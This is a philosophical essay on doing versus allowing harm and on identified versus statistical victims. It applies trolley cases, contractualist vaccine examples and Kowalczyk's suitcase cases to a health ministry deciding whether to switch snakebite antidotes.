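The claim that giving a useless antidote only lets patients die depends on taking an untreated snakebite as the baseline. Kamm describes a view on which an act makes the world worse than some baseline, while an omission keeps the world at that baseline or returns it there. A useless antidote leaves the patient no worse off than an untreated bite would. But if the baseline is the care that the hospital now gives, the switch makes 500 people worse off, and giving them the useless antidote might count as killing them.

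McMahan studied cases in which someone removes existing protection. In one, which Woollard recounts, a person jumps from a burning building towards a safety net that a firefighter has placed below. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two people jumping from another building, McMahan thinks that the firefighter only lets the first jumper die. On his account, people who withdraw protection allow harm if they provided it themselves and it either still depends on their help or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise they do harm.

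On this test, a ministry that stops supplying a drug usually allows harm, because it provided the drug and each patient needs a new dose. This holds even for a patient with a chronic disease who has taken the drug for years. Removing an implant that would have kept working by itself, or seizing pills that patients have already bought, counts as doing harm. Woollard tests the idea with a man who wants to move a net to save his wife when someone else is about to land on it. He may move the net if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the other person.

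But it is unclear who a public supply of antidote belongs to. The ministry buys it, though with taxpayers' money and for patients, who may be legally entitled to effective treatment. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue that McMahan reasons in the wrong order. He counts removing a resource as letting someone die when it properly belongs to the person removing it. They suspect that he does so because he already thinks the removal is permissible. If so, calling it "letting die" cannot help to show that it is permissible.

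They propose a test that ignores ownership. Roughly, you let something happen if it would have happened had you made no decision. Unplugging a life-support machine therefore causes death, no matter who owns the machine. For a ministry, the result may depend on its paperwork. If orders for the old antidote renew automatically, the 500 would live if the ministry made no decision, so the switch causes their deaths. If the supply contract is about to expire, there would be no antidote if the ministry made no decision and the 500 would die, so signing a contract for the new one merely lets them die. It is hard to believe that their families should care which kind of contract it was. Persson and Savulescu would not be troubled by this, because they deny that the difference between killing and letting die matters morally.

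They also describe a patient whose body has adapted so thoroughly to a drug that stopping it would bring on a fatal shock. Withdrawing the drug would then produce a new cause of death. A ministry replacing a long-term drug should look for this danger, because the change could kill patients who were doing well. It may be able to avoid this by keeping those patients on the old drug and giving the new one only to people who start treatment later.

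In the snakebite case, the switch affects only patients who are bitten after it. Suppose a woman with a gene that makes the new antidote fail is bitten the day after the switch and dies. She would have lived if she had been bitten two days earlier. But nobody has taken anything from her, because she had never received or needed the old antidote before the switch.

Timing alone cannot explain this. Quinn imagined a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace, but one day rushes off to save some friends. If the neighbour freezes, the man has let him die, although the neighbour was in no danger when the man left. Woollard concludes that it does not matter whether the threat begins before or after a person acts. The woman's case depends on whether she had any claim to the old antidote in particular. Suppose a newly built hospital had to choose between the two antidotes, each useless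 to some patients. It would order the new one, and few people would accuse it of harming the patients for whom only the old one works. The woman is in the same position as those patients, except that her hospital used to stock the old one.

A farmer might have a better complaint if he knows which gene he has and has kept working among snakes because the hospital stocks an antidote that works for him. A sudden switch to another antidote would expose him to a danger he could have avoided. The ministry could address much of this complaint by announcing the change well in advance.

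### Whether a health ministry can stand aside

Thomson thought we are right to feel some difference between the driver, whose employer makes him responsible for everyone the trolley might harm, and a passer-by. A ministry is much more like the driver. It exists to see that patients get treatment, and it would wrong all 4,200 by providing none. Thomson's later argument for leaving the trolley alone relies on the passer-by doing the five no injustice if he walks on. The ministry has no such option, because each time it reorders the old antidote, it chooses the drug that will fail 600 people whom the other would save, and it owes them a reason for that choice.

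Having a duty to act does not by itself widen what someone may do to fulfil it. Foot observed that a parent, who has the strictest duty to feed a starving child, may not commit murder to get the food. Kamm makes a similar point about taking a stranger's car to get someone to hospital. The life at stake justifies taking the car, whether the person who takes it is a volunteer or has a duty to help. The ministry's role does matter when both antidotes are merely useless to some patients. A private charity might be free to go on supplying the old one, but the ministry needs a good reason not to switch. When the new antidote is poisonous, the ministry's role does not settle whether it may use it.

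The ministry's responsibility also does not turn every wrongful failure to save someone into a killing. A mother who starves her baby acts as badly as many killers, but Persson and Savulescu would still say that she let the baby die. Similarly, a ministry that kept the worse antidote without good reason could wrong the 600 without killing them.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that Kamm described a self-driving ambulance in 1996. Its makers must program it in advance either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it sometimes hits pedestrians, or never to do so. This case is closer to a ministry's choice than a single runaway trolley is, because one decision settles what will happen in many later emergencies, as a choice of antidote does. Nyholm adds that Kamm sees important differences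 between the ambulance and real driverless cars. Kamm's 2020 chapter "The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem" deals with driverless cars and medical treatments together, and in *Rights and Their Limits* (2022) she considers whether the trolley problem can help determine people's rights when doctors provide treatment.

One reason for caution is that traffic cases usually involve someone outside the rescue. In an example from Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a trolley is taking an injured passenger to hospital when the driver sees a person stuck on the track. The driver must stop, even though the passenger will die. The person on the track gains nothing from the journey and would be safe without it. Patients who receive a poisonous antidote are more like the passenger, because they are already in danger and the treatment that kills some of them is an attempt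 to save them. A constraint that protects pedestrians from ambulances may therefore protect these patients less, though it still matters to the 500 that another treatment would have saved them.

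## Whether the patients who would die can be identified

A health minister may feel easier about a change of treatment that will kill 500 unnamed patients than about one that will kill 500 patients whose names the minister knows. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing the names should affect the choice.

### Four situations

The people whom a decision would kill can be in any of four situations, depending on what anyone knows or could find out.

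| Victims | Before the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The decision-maker can single them out | The hospital has tested every snakebite patient |
| **Findable** | Nobody knows who they are, but a test would show it | A gene test exists, and nobody has used it |
| **Hidden** | Something already settles who they are, but no test can show it | The same genes matter, and no test exists |
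| **Picked by chance** | Nothing yet settles who they are | Players spin the cylinder after choosing a gun |

Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, makes similar distinctions and reserves the word "statistical" for the people picked by chance. When a country vaccinates its whole population, for instance, there may be no fact about who would have died without the vaccine. There is such a fact about hidden victims, and it may be discovered later, as when a pathologist finds the gene in a patient who died on the new antidote.

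The snakebite patients move down the table as the hospital becomes less able to test them. The roulette players can move too. If the cylinder has stopped before a player chooses a gun, the bullet's position is already fixed and the victim is hidden. The customers in Gelman and Mikhaeil's Social Security example are known victims, because the company can list them before it acts.

### Three vaccines for a million children

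Johann Frick argues that known victims have a special claim. He works within *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so contractualists compare objections one person at a time and do not add them up. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of a worker suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none has an objection as strong as his, so the station should interrupt the broadcast.

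In Frick's main example, from "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018) examines the article in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

| | Effect on the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaccine 1** | All survive, each with one leg permanently paralysed | 0 |
| **Vaccine 2** | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
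| **Vaccine 3** | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 known children die because their genes make it useless | 1,000 |

*Ex post contractualists* compare the objections that people will have once the outcome is known. With Vaccine 2, at least one child will almost certainly die, and a child who dies has a stronger objection than one with a paralysed leg. Ex post contractualists therefore choose Vaccine 1, and they have little reason to distinguish Vaccine 2 from Vaccine 3.

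*Ex ante contractualists*, including Frick, compare people's prospects at the time of the decision and discount each possible harm according to how unlikely it is. On this view, a child's objection to Vaccine 2 is only a thousandth as strong as an objection to certain death, and weaker than the objection to certain paralysis of a leg.

Frick supports this approach by considering one child at a time. Suppose that Ann is the only patient and that her doctor cares only about her good. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to Ann, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, so the doctor should choose Vaccine 2. Each of the million children faces the same odds as Ann, so the same reasoning holds for all of them. If a child dies, the government can truthfully tell the parents that it chose what was best for their child, given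 what it knew. Frick concludes that contractualists should accept the *ex ante Pareto principle*, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person a better expected result than any other option.

The government cannot say this to the parents of the 1,000 known children if it picks Vaccine 3. Vaccine 3 is worth 0 to those children and Vaccine 1 is worth 8, while each of the other children would gain only 2 from getting Vaccine 3 instead of Vaccine 1. A loss of 8 is a stronger objection than a loss of 2, so Frick forbids Vaccine 3 but permits Vaccine 2. With Vaccine 2, he writes, "we know that someone will die", and with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die". Anyone who only added up the benefits would see no difference between Vaccines 2 and 3, because both have an expected total of 9.99 million, against 8 million for Vaccine 1.

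Ex post contractualism rules out too much. Żuradzki points out that we vaccinate newborns against serious but non-fatal diseases although the vaccine may, very rarely, kill a child. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, adds that critics have raised the same objection with aviation and bridge building as examples. Scanlon first held the ex post view and later moved to the ex ante one, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

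Suikkanen also recounts Frick's argument about Clara, the only patient, who dies after receiving Vaccine 2. She has no complaint, because the vaccine was the best bet for her. Ex post contractualists must say that a child who faces the same odds in a mass campaign and dies does have a complaint, because someone in the campaign was bound to die. Frick does not see how facts about what would have happened to other children can strengthen this child's complaint.

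But if the government has justified the risk to every child in advance, it is unclear what it owes the families of those who die. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that in many cases ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of risky but socially useful activities should receive compensation.

### The same reasoning with the antidotes

The snakebite ministry has no option like Vaccine 1, because some patients die whichever antidote it chooses. Suppose the hospital must still give everyone the same antidote, and set aside for now whether the new one poisons people or merely fails to work. An ex ante contractualist would ask how much the choice affects each patient's chance of survival, which depends on the tests the hospital has used.

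| The hospital has tested for | Chance of survival gained from keeping the old antidote | Chance of survival gained from switching | Ex ante contractualist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither gene** | None | 1/42 for each of 4,200 | Switch |
| **The gene that defeats the old antidote** | 1/7 for each of 3,500 | 6/7 for each of 700 | Switch |
| **The gene that defeats the new antidote** | 5/6 for each of 600 | 1/6 for each of 3,600 | Keep the old |
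| **Both genes** | Certain survival for 500 | Certain survival for 600 | Claims are equally strong |

The number of deaths under each antidote does not change from row to row. Yet a ministry that strictly followed Frick's reasoning would accept 100 extra deaths if its laboratory happened to stock one testing kit rather than the other. It is hard to believe that the right choice for the same 4,200 patients depends on which kit is in stock.

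When the hospital has tested for both genes, the ministry faces a tie between equally strong claims. Scanlon lets numbers break such ties, which favours the switch. Other philosophers have challenged his argument for this, but Rüger finds it highly plausible that two claims should prevail over one equally strong claim. So even a complete list of the victims does not give contractualists a clear reason to keep the old antidote. Known victims have a stronger case in Frick's example because the government can save them by imposing a lesser harm on everyone else.

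### Hidden children and opaque boxes

Rüger replaces Vaccine 3 with a vaccine that will not work for 1,000 unidentified children. The government has tested all million children and found exactly 1,000 with the fatal gene, but its system has broken down, and nobody can match the results to names. For each child the vaccine has an expected value of 9.99, the same as Vaccine 2, so Frick must permit it. Rüger sees no important difference between this vaccine and Vaccine 3, since each is certain not to work for 1,000 particular children, who will die.

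Rüger then imagines two such vaccines, each useless to a different group of 1,000 children who cannot yet be identified. The government has no reason to prefer either vaccine, so it picks one at random. Before anyone receives it, engineers recover the data that show which children it will fail. Rüger thinks that changing to the other vaccine now would be arbitrary, because it would save one group of 1,000 by sacrificing another. Frick's approach seems to require the change, since each identified child faces certain death under the chosen vaccine, while the other vaccine appears to put every child at a risk of only 0.1%.

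In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass and the other 25 are extra-heavy glass. The villain will either shoot Zeta dead or fire at the other 25 boxes, where flying debris will disfigure the people inside, leaving each at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If nobody chooses, he will kill them all. Contractualists would protect Zeta, because no one else has nearly as much to lose.

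Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If the villain fires at that box, each hostage has 25 chances in 26 of escaping unharmed, for an expected value of about 9.62. If he fires at the others, the expected value is about 9.52. Every hostage would want him to fire at the weak box, and ex ante contractualists must agree.

Rüger objects that this lets many small injuries outweigh a death, which contractualism was supposed to prevent. The outcome depends on the number of hostages. If the strong boxes held 19 people instead of 25, the calculation would favour protecting the person in the weak one, although no one's possible injury would have changed. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", and he could add that the hostages would ask for it. That is a good answer as long as all of them are equally ignorant. It is less convincing to the person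 in the weak box, who will die so that others can avoid disfigurement.

The boxes give little support to a defender of the old antidote, though. The switch leads to the deaths of 500 patients who would have lived, but it saves 600 others from death, not just from a minor injury.

Suikkanen proposes a compromise between the two kinds of contractualism, in which people could object after the event both to the harm they suffered and to the risk under which they had to live. With Vaccine 1, each child could complain of a paralysed leg and of having been certain to get it. A child who dies from Vaccine 2 could complain of death and of having faced a very small risk of it. If living under a risk is a serious enough complaint, Vaccine 2 is the better choice, and the known children who would die with Vaccine 3 have a stronger complaint than those who die from Vaccine 2 by bad luck. But this depends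 on how much weight the risk receives, which Suikkanen leaves open, so the proposal does not settle which vaccine a ministry should choose.

### Whether it matters that chance picks the victim

Steuwer thinks the important distinction is between victims whose identity is already fixed but unknown and victims who will be determined by chance. Steuwer uses cases devised by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. To stop a deadly pathogen, the US government must release either a hazard over Florida that will make a man called Bob Johnson lose his leg, or dust over California that will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In one version, the victim is the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. In another, a giant roulette wheel in the sky determines the victim by a truly random process.

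Otsuka would let Bob lose his leg in both the gene case and the wheel case. An ex ante contractualist like Frick would save the leg in both, because each Californian's risk is only one in forty million. Steuwer would protect the Californian with the gene but allow the government to use the wheel. One particular person already has the predisposition, and the dust is certain to kill them. The president could address a justification to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" without knowing that person's name, but before the wheel spins, nobody fits the description of the person it will kill.

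Steuwer thinks the moral question is whether the government could justify its act to the victim, which it can do without knowing who the victim is. Names, birth dates and addresses would make it easier to deliver a letter giving that justification, but he thinks they have no moral importance.

One of Steuwer's examples closely resembles the snakebite hospital. A doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. The doctor doesn't know who has which, and must give both the same treatment. Steuwer says the doctor should not conclude that their interests coincide because each has a 50% chance of either disease, since one will gain from the treatment at the other's expense. Similarly, a switch at the untested hospital improves every patient's known odds but still sets 500 patients' interests against those of 600 others. Steuwer allows contractualists to add up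 claims of similar strength, which favours the switch. With the guns, where chance determines the victims, the switch simply lowers everyone's risk.

This approach requires a ministry to know whether patients' outcomes are settled in advance, which doctors seldom know. Frick treats all the probabilities in his examples as measures of ignorance and denies that real chance would make a moral difference. Rüger agrees that it would not and doubts that physical chance even exists. The same difficulty arises with the guns, since Steuwer's reasoning would change once the cylinder stopped, although the player would notice nothing.

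### When a ministry may skip the test

For Frick, whether the government must treat findable victims as known victims depends on the cost of finding them. If a test for the gene were simple and free, the government would have to treat the children as known victims and choose Vaccine 1. If the test were extremely expensive, it could use the other vaccine without testing. It could tell each family that there are justifiable limits on what it can spend investigating one child, and that the vaccine was very likely to help.

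Żuradzki objects that Frick's distinction does not cover most real tests, which are neither free nor extremely expensive. The distinction also means that the right vaccine could change as soon as a laboratory invents a cheaper test. In many cases, Żuradzki adds, the right vaccine would depend on how inclined a decision-maker is to find out who the victims are.

Requiring a free test raises a further problem. If the government skips the test and uses the vaccine that fails 1,000 children, each child's prospects have an expected value of 9.99. If it tests first, it will learn which 1,000 children that vaccine would fail, and Frick's principles will then require Vaccine 1, which is worth 8. Judging by their own child's prospects, all the parents should ask the government not to test. So the single-child argument cannot explain why the government must use a free test. Frick needs another reason,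 perhaps that officials cannot excuse themselves by appealing to ignorance they could easily have avoided.

The case for testing is much stronger if the result can change which treatment each patient receives. A snakebite hospital with both antidotes in stock would need to test only for the gene that makes the new one ineffective. It could then give the old one to the 600 patients who have that gene, all but 100 of whom would survive. Compared with giving everyone the new antidote, 4,200 tests would prevent 500 deaths, about one for every eight tests. Using Banzhaf's illustrative figure of $5 million for a statistical life, the hospital should be willing to pay almost $600,000 for each test.

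Testing saves fewer lives per test when the relevant gene is rare. If the government in Frick's example could produce both Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 3, it would have to test a million children to save 1,000, so by the same calculation it should pay at most $5,000 per test. Many medical tests cost far less than that, including the kind of blood test that can screen children before they receive the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia. A ministry that rejects testing as too expensive should therefore show its calculations.

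Even if everyone must get the same antidote, a test can warn people such as the farmer who works among snakes, in time for them to take precautions.

### Treating the sick or protecting the healthy

Most of the general debate about favouring identified people concerns whom to help. In 2009 the philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler discussed how to divide a limited AIDS budget between drugs for people with the disease and prevention of new infections. They argued that prevention could save more lives, and that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". They saw no moral basis for giving priority to people who are ill now if all lives have equal worth. Frick challenges their argument in his chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*.

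Frick's argument is easiest to follow in an example. Jones, a miner, is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick first compares Jones with one of these miners, whose risk would fall by two percentage points. Jones has the stronger claim. Adding the other 99 miners does not strengthen anyone's claim, so Frick would rescue Jones.

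Rüger replies that this argument favours Jones because he is in greater danger, and gives no reason to favour identified people as such. Suppose that rescuers hear knocking from the shaft but cannot tell which of the 101 miners is trapped there. Each miner now has about a 1% chance of being the trapped one. Better safety would reduce each miner's risk by nearly two percentage points, so an ex ante contractualist would have to leave the trapped man to die. If Frick answers that "the miner who is knocking" is enough to identify him, then "the children with the gene" should be enough to identify the hidden children, and Frick could no longer permit the vaccine that fails them.

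Frick also admits that his argument goes too far when the numbers grow. With 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 deaths on average, and Frick accepts that if enough deaths are expected, we should let Jones die. At that point he would appeal to other moral reasons, such as the much greater loss of life. That seems sensible, but it leaves him without a rule for deciding how many extra deaths are too many.

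The bioethicist Tony Hope argued for prevention with another mining story, which Kelleher (2013) examines in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*. A larger rescue party is safer for each rescuer. With 100 rescuers, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and with 100,000 rescuers, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Anyone who has agreed to help should therefore want the largest party. But the expected number of rescuers killed to save one miner is 0.1 in the small party and 10 in the large one. Hope thought that health services make the same mistake when they pay for costly treatments and neglect cheap prevention. Kelleher points out that the rescuers take on a new risk, whereas patients who go without a preventive drug keep the risk they already had. Even so, Kelleher defends prevention and denies that the small benefit to each person weakens the case for it.

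Norman Daniels, an editor of *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, gives a more cautious defence of helping the person in greatest danger. In his example, which Kelleher retells, Alice will die unless she gets all five available tablets. Five other people each have a one in five chance of dying from the same disease, which one tablet each would remove. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels would give the tablets to Alice because he thinks that concentrating a risk on one person matters morally, though perhaps only enough to break ties. At first he doubted that preferring identified victims had any moral force, but arguments on both sides convinced him that reasonable people could disagree. A ministry that spends more on identified patients is therefore making a choice its citizens may fairly contest, and it should give them its reasons.

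Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* tries to explain why the person in greatest danger should have priority, and how much. It proposes that chances of survival have *decreasing marginal moral value*, so an extra percentage point usually does more good when it goes to someone with a low chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a chance is its square root. Rescuing the trapped miner raises one person's chance from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Raising 100 miners from 98% to 99% gains only about 0.5, so the ministry should rescue the trapped miner even though each option saves one life on average. Raising them from 97% to 99%, as in Frick's example, gains about 1.01, which makes the two options almost equal. A programme that improved the chances of ten million miners by ten points each would easily outweigh the rescue.

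So Stefánsson can favour the trapped miner without giving him absolute priority. The argument is also consistent with Brock's principle that all lives have equal moral worth, since a rise in someone's chance from 10% to 20% counts the same whoever receives it. It implies that identified patients have less priority in poor countries, where the people who would benefit from prevention often have low chances too.

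Stefánsson concedes that the value of an extra percentage point of survival chance may start to rise when someone is already very close to certain survival. Much preventive medicine is for people in that position, and for them the argument could reverse. The argument is also meant to use objective chances, which do not change when doctors learn more about a patient. If a gene already makes each snakebite patient's chance of survival either 0 or 1, switching treatments raises that chance from 0 to 1 for 600 people and lowers it from 1 to 0 for 500. The argument then favours the switch, whether or not the hospital has tested anyone for the gene.

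A more recent contractualist argument depends on whether the person at risk exists. Steuwer had discussed the principle that we should treat two risks alike if they cause the same number of deaths on average. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, tests it with a case in which someone must either fire a gun once at a person or destroy a box. The gun has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and the box has a one in six chance of containing someone. Each option kills one-sixth of a person on average, but Zameska would destroy the box. Contractualists owe a justification to actual people, and someone is certainly standing in front of the gun. If the decision-maker fires the gun and the box turns out to be empty, they will have endangered a real person to protect nobody.

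The same reasoning seems to favour destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska answers that this difficulty comes from contractualists' general refusal to add up claims, and accepts that some readers will take it as a reason to reject contractualism altogether.

Zameska's idea could also apply to a ministry that has only a trial's death rates. The ministry would know that the new antidote would save at least 100 of its next 4,200 patients, but could not be sure that it would harm anyone. If people who certainly have a claim take priority over people who may not exist, the ministry should switch. If the trial also reports deaths separately for patients with and without breathing trouble, the ministry learns that switching would certainly harm some patients too. The patients it would save and the patients it would harm then both certainly exist, so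 neither group has priority for this reason.

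## When a switch improves everyone's chances but harms someone

If the new antidote poisons patients who have a certain gene, a constraint against doing harm counts against switching to it. But while the hospital has tested nobody for the gene, switching also improves every patient's chances. Anyone who accepts such a constraint has to decide whether it still applies when, as far as anyone knows, the patients it protects would be better off without it.

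### Three people in suitcases

Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (2022) reduces the problem to three people. In its *Opaque Footbridge* case, A, B and C are each inside a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. A bystander can push a lever that drops the suitcase from the bridge, which will stop the trolley and kill the person inside. If the bystander pushes it, each person has a one in three chance of dying instead of two in three.

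*Transparent Footbridge* is the same except that everyone knows who is in which suitcase. If A is on the bridge, pulling the lever moves A from certain survival to certain death and saves B and C.

| | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| **No constraint** | Push | Push |
| **Strict constraint** | Don't push | Don't push |
| **Middle view** | Push | Don't push |

People who accept no constraint push in both cases because one death is better than two. People who accept a strict constraint reason that dropping the suitcase off the bridge kills the person inside, whether or not anybody knows that person's name. The middle view keeps the constraint but makes an exception when an option gives everyone a better expected result, as the ex ante Pareto principle requires. Kowalczyk calls this middle view "ex-ante deontology". Deontology is the usual name for moral theories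 that contain constraints.

### Why ignorance might lift the constraint

The philosopher Robert Nozick, a leading defender of constraints, wrote that they "reflect the fact of our separate existences", because a person whom we harm for the sake of others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Kowalczyk suggests that this reason does not apply in Opaque Footbridge, where each person gets a doubled chance of survival in return for the risk of falling. A strict defender can instead read Nozick as concerned with the person who actually falls, who gets nothing because they would have lived if the bystander had left the lever alone.

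Thomson developed the middle view much further between her 1985 defence of turning the trolley and her 2008 change of mind. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) asks how the six people came to be on the tracks. Suppose the trolley company promised the one person on the side track, a gardener, that the track was not in use, while the other five are thrill-seekers who climbed a fence past a warning sign. Thomson holds that a passer-by must not turn the trolley in this case. But suppose all six are workmen, and the company drew lots that morning to decide where each would work. Before the draw, each man had a five in six chance of surviving if a passer-by would turn the trolley and a one in six chance otherwise, so turning it was "to the advantage of all".

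By three in the afternoon, turning the trolley means certain death for the man on the side track. Thomson thinks this makes no moral difference. In the morning, everyone's chances were better because a passer-by would turn the trolley even if whoever was on the side track objected. A passer-by who gave way to such objections would improve nobody's chances. The only change since the morning is that people now know who is on the side track.

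Thomson does not rely on what the workmen would have agreed to. A doctor may cut off the leg of an unconscious man trapped under a fallen tree, if that is the only way to save him, because it is good for him. The operation would still be good for him even if the doctor shook him awake and he refused out of pain or confusion. Thomson claims only that the passer-by may turn the trolley, not that he must.

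The argument depends on the draw. If some workmen, whom Thomson calls beam fitters, always worked alone, a policy of turning trolleys would be bad for them from the start. She explains the surgeon's case similarly. Healthy adults know that they are healthy, so it would never be to their advantage for surgeons to cut up healthy people.

Thomson's argument fits the two guns easily, because the player chooses a gun before the cylinder spins. It is harder to apply to the snakebite patients, who got their genes long before the ministry chose an antidote. A patient with the wrong gene is therefore like a beam fitter who does not know his own job, a case Thomson doesn't discuss. Since she gives so much weight to what healthy people know, she might have accepted shared ignorance in place of the lottery, in which case her argument would permit the switch at the untested hospital.

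### One patient at a time

In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), the philosopher Caspar Hare reaches the same verdict on Opaque Footbridge by a different argument. He starts from the idea that it is fine to do what is best in expectation for a person when nobody else is affected. Many such acts can add up to one act towards a group, so he concludes that it is also fine to do what is best in expectation for the group.

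To apply this to the footbridge, Hare adds a second track with its own trolley, its own bridge and three suitcases full of sand. In Kowalczyk's version, a bystander has three buttons. Button *a* moves A to the matching position on the second track and drops the suitcase from the second bridge, stopping the second trolley. A then dies only if A was on the bridge, so pressing the button cuts A's risk from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. Hare argues that the bystander should press each button, but pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge.

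Kowalczyk points out that if pressing *a* would lead the bystander to press *b* and *c* too, then the choice about *a* is really a choice about all three, and a believer in the strict constraint can refuse to press *a*. To close this gap, Kowalczyk replaces the buttons with a timer.

| When the bystander stops the timer | Who moves to the second track |
|---|---|
| **12:00** | Nobody, and the survivor suffers a mild trauma |
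| **12:30** | A, B and C |
| **13:00** | A and B |
| **13:30** | A |
| **Never** | Nobody |

At 13:30, stopping helps A and affects nobody else, so the bystander should stop. The bystander can foresee this at 13:00 and help B by stopping then, without making anyone worse off. Likewise, stopping at 12:30 helps C. So at 12:00 the bystander knows that waiting will lead to moving all three, which amounts to dropping the suitcase from the bridge. Anyone with a strict constraint must therefore stop the timer at once. Two people die and the third suffers a trauma, although letting the timer run out would have led to the same two deaths and no trauma.

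The argument is less contrived in a hospital, where doctors treat people one at a time. If a doctor has one untested patient and both antidotes, the new one gives that patient a better chance, and using it changes nothing for any other patient. If 4,200 doctors each choose this way, together they do what the ministry would do by switching. Someone who objects to the ministry's order must either object to each of those injections or explain why the ministry may not order what each doctor ought to do. Frick's argument about Ann and the vaccines has the same structure.

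Hare is more permissive about known victims than the middle view is. He thinks a bystander who knows who is in each suitcase may either push or refuse, because that knowledge makes the reasons on the two sides too different to rank. He had gone further in his 2013 book. According to Harman's *Review of The Limits of Kindness* (2015), he argues there that a rational and decent person would kill a known woman, Amy, to save Brian and Celia, and he reaches this conclusion through a long series of imaginary worlds, each slightly better for the people in it than the last.

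### When the name comes out halfway

Kowalczyk's objection to the middle view concerns cases where people learn the victim's identity after the decision but before the death. In *Case One*, the lever is rusty, so the bystander must push it from noon until the trolley arrives at 13:15. By 13:00, everyone will have looked out of their suitcases. If the bystander stops then, the person on the bridge will realise how close they came to a terrible death and suffer a mild trauma.

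At noon nobody knows who is where, so a bystander who holds the middle view starts pushing the lever. At one o'clock the bystander sees, for example, that A is on the bridge. Pushing is now bad for A, so the constraint applies again and the bystander stops. The two people on the track die, as they would have if nobody had touched the lever, and A's suffering saves no one. The same would happen if B or C were on the bridge, so the bystander could have predicted this outcome at noon.

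A bystander with foresight would leave the rusty lever alone. But foresight leads to a different failure in *Case Two*, where the lever moves easily and the bystander can drop the suitcase at either noon or one o'clock. Dropping it at noon forces the two survivors to listen to an hour of screaming. Waiting until one and then pushing would be better for them and no worse for the person who falls. But the bystander knows that at one o'clock, with the victim in plain view, he or she will refuse to push. Waiting therefore gives each person a two in three risk of death, while pushing at noon gives each a one in three risk and leaves the survivors with a mild trauma. So the bystander pushes at noon, making two people suffer to avoid learning who is in the suitcases.

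A defender might say that waiting and then pushing is not really an option for someone whose conscience will forbid the push at one o'clock. Kowalczyk answers that nothing outside that person prevents it.

The remaining way out is to make a plan and stick to it, as Thomson's argument allows. Kowalczyk objects that this makes the distant past matter too much. Suppose that in 2020 someone faces Transparent Footbridge, having predicted in 1990 that A, B and C would end up there. On Thomson's view, it matters whether the 1990 prediction included who would be on the bridge. If it did not, pushing was once in everyone's interest and is still permissible thirty years later. This is hard to believe, and it is unclear how far back one would have to look. Thomson's view also undermines the common belief that nobody may throw a bystander in front of a trolley, since there may always have been some earlier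 time when doing so was in everyone's interest.

These objections are weaker against a public body than against a lone bystander. A ministry can hold itself only to policies that it has adopted and announced, and nobody announced anything in 1990. Kowalczyk sets this version aside because loyalty to one's own plans seems too private a reason for killing someone. That objection is fair against a private intention, but other people rely on a published policy.

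Kowalczyk concludes that we should give up the constraint and push in both cases.

### A test that arrives after the switch

Suppose the ministry adopts the new antidote for all 4,200 patients. The old one doesn't work for some people, and the new one poisons some. Before the first injection, a laboratory produces a genetic test that identifies the 500 patients who would live with the old antidote and die from the new one. The hospital must inject everyone with the same drug.

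On the middle view, the minister was right to adopt the new antidote and must now go back to the old one. Then 700 patients die, as they would have if the ministry had never switched. If the change back also takes a day, and the delay leaves 30 of the survivors with damaged muscles, those 30 have been harmed without any reduction in deaths.

A minister who foresaw this might try to act before the test results came in. Suppose the ministry could inject everyone today with a crude batch that gives survivors a week of fever, or tomorrow with a purified batch. If it waited, the results would arrive and it would go back to the old antidote, so each patient's risk would be one in six instead of the one in seven from injecting today. The minister would therefore order the crude batch, and 3,600 survivors would have a fever that the purified batch would have spared them. The minister would even have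 a reason to pay the laboratory to keep the results secret. In Rüger's example of the recovered data, Frick's principles require a change of vaccine at the last moment, which shows a similar instability.

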